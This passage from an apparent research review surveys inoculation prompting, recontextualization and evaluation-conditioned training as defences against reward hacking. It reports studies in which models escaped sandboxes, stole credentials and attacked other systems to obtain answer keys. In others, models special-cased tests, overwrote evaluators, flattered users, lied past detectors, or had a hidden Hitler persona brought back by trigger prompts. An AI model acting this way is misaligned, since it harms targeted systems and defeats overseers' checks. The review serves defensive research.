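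Anthropic's researchers also treat inoculation as one safeguard among several. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It had never made an unauthorised attack before that training. The researchers advise laboratories to search environments for loopholes, monitor training transcripts, and use general techniques such as inoculation to limit the harm from hacks that these checks miss.

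### When the behaviour comes back

A model can behave well under its normal prompt and still have learned the bad behaviour. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models seemed normal without a system prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought out the misbehaviour, and even "You write secure code" brought out some of it.

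Dubiński and colleagues found the same with prompts that have nothing to do with code or evil, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code misbehaved under these prompts.

Their most striking test used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when questions had the unusual formatting of the biographical examples. The team then trained ten models with an added instruction, or inoculation prompt: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the training instruction as the system prompt, the rate was close to 100%, higher than with no inoculation. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters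 also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, though the models varied widely. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so these results show a possible failure, not a typical rate.

These models learned from answers from other sources. Training on a model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does, should add less of the behaviour. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers written either by itself or by another model. Under the exact training prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time after training on its own answers and 22% after training on the other model's. Training on its own answers also removed the misbehaviour that similar or opposite prompts had triggered. Using a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 as well, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training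 data generally reduced the misbehaviour too, but did not eliminate it.

Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation may be worthwhile, as long as developers do not treat good results on standard tests as proof of safety. Wichers and colleagues found a related drawback: two of their six models became more likely to comply with requests for the bad behaviour. They suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. Their preliminary results also suggest that protection may weaken over longer training, perhaps because the model gradually stops interpreting the added instruction in its original sense. They propose mixing in general instruction-following data to address this.

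### Recontextualization

Recontextualization addresses the extra cheating that inoculation can cause during reinforcement learning. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, use one prompt to generate answers and another to learn from them:

1. Generate answers under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, such as "always write a general solution".
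2. Score the answers with the usual, flawed reward.
3. Replace the prompt with one that permits or requests the bad behaviour, such as an instruction to do anything to pass the tests.
4. Update the policy as if it had written the answers in response to the new prompt.

The prompt that discourages hacking should produce fewer hacks. When an honest answer earns a high reward, the policy learns to be honest even if the prompt allows cheating. If the policy hacks anyway and is highly rewarded, it learns to do so only when the prompt allows it.

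Recontextualization reduced four kinds of bad behaviour: writing poor answers to satisfy a simple metric, adding special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that evaluates code, and flattering users (sycophancy). In the sycophancy experiment, which is the closest to RLHF, a language model judged the answers, and the reward combined their quality with how sycophantic they were. After three rounds of training, recontextualization produced answers as good as those from ordinary training, with less sycophancy.

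On the simple metrics, the amount of gaming depended on how the generation and training prompts differed. For each question, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers and was trained on the one that scored best on a metric such as length or keywords. Using the same prompt for generation and training increased gaming, whether that prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or was neutral. Training with a more permissive prompt than the one used for generation reduced gaming below its original level. Encouraging gaming during generation but not during training could produce a reward hacker even when every label was correct.

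A general request to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than naming the exact trick for each task, so developers may not need to anticipate every exploit. For inoculation, by contrast, precise descriptions seemed to help, but no study has compared general and specific prompts across both methods in one environment.

In an early experiment, the reward favoured lies that escaped a detector, and recontextualization seemed to make the model more honest. The team later found that random training prompts did about as well. GRPO compares an answer's new probability with its old one and ignores changes outside a set range. Swapping the prompt pushed many answers outside that range, so the policy learned less from a bad reward. The team now recommends a different calculation and has updated its experiments.

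Recontextualization may also do worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it to 6.0%. In several settings, the recontextualized models were slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because they had learned from answers that did not follow the prompt. The effect of much longer training is uncertain.

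The team argues that known flaws in a reward can be hard to remove, in response to the objection that developers should fix the reward instead. For example, human raters often favour flattery, and there is no simple way to collect ratings without that bias.

### Evaluation-conditioned training

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August, keep the training prompt honest about the quality of the feedback:

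1. Attach a label to each training example that describes its evaluator, including any bias.
2. Train the policy with that evaluator's reward or examples.
3. When people use the model, attach a label that describes a strict or unbiased evaluator.

The hope is that the model learns how answers should change with the evaluator and can then infer what an evaluator better than any in training would want.

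In the addition experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's sum was right. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's sum | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Agreeing with a wrong sum received more reward than objecting when s was above 1, and less when it was below 1. If the values were evenly spread, both responses would receive an average reward of 1, so training would not favor objecting in a policy without labels. A policy with labels could learn to object when s was low. At test time its label was 0%, stricter than any in training.

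The other experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on political answers with a progressive or conservative slant, either strong or moderate. Each training answer had a label naming its slant, and the label at test time was "UNBIASED". Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the model treated paired requests from opposite political sides equally well.

Both experiments included a version with shuffled labels, the control that a test of conditioned reward models also needs.

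| Measure | Untouched model | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement on sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |
| Even-handedness | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Refusals of political requests | 8.7% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Shuffled labels brought no benefit, so the improvement came from the information in the labels rather than the extra text. But in three of the nine addition runs with correct labels, the model kept the original model's tendency to agree. False agreement averaged 21.6% across the nine runs, so if it stayed around 45% in those three, it averaged about 10% in the other six. The overall average is therefore not typical of a single run, as the method seems to work either well or hardly at all.

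The addition experiment also helped the model considerably, because the evaluator already rewarded honesty whenever s was below 1 and the model only had to extend that pattern. The political experiment was harder because every training answer had a slant. Correct labels recovered just under half of the even-handedness that biased training had removed. Leaving out the biased data, where possible, would have worked better, since the untouched model scored 82.0%, although it refused more often. Harris and colleagues reply that they were asking how much the labels can recover when the training data are already biased.

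They also caution that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the political training answers, so a judge from the same model family may have favoured some styles. They have not yet compared their method directly with inoculation.

### Disagreements between people

None of these methods reconciles conflicting preferences. Inoculation and recontextualization require someone to have already decided which behaviour is bad. In the college-grant example, a developer who knew that the reward wrongly favoured leaving out the grant could write a training prompt that permits the omission. The developer would have to find that error some other way, because the pooled labels don't show it. When Ana wants a short answer and Ben wants a long one, there is no bad behaviour to describe, because only Ana considers length a fault.

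Evaluation-conditioned training comes closer to handling conflicting preferences, since a label could describe an annotator's taste instead of an evaluator's reliability. The policy would then be conditioned on user preferences, but each user would still need the right label. The method is useful against reward hacking because the policy can be conditioned on a stricter evaluator than any in training, and a dispute about taste has no equivalent step. The "UNBIASED" label made the model treat political requests more equally, but the experiment did not test whether progressive or conservative readers preferred its answers.
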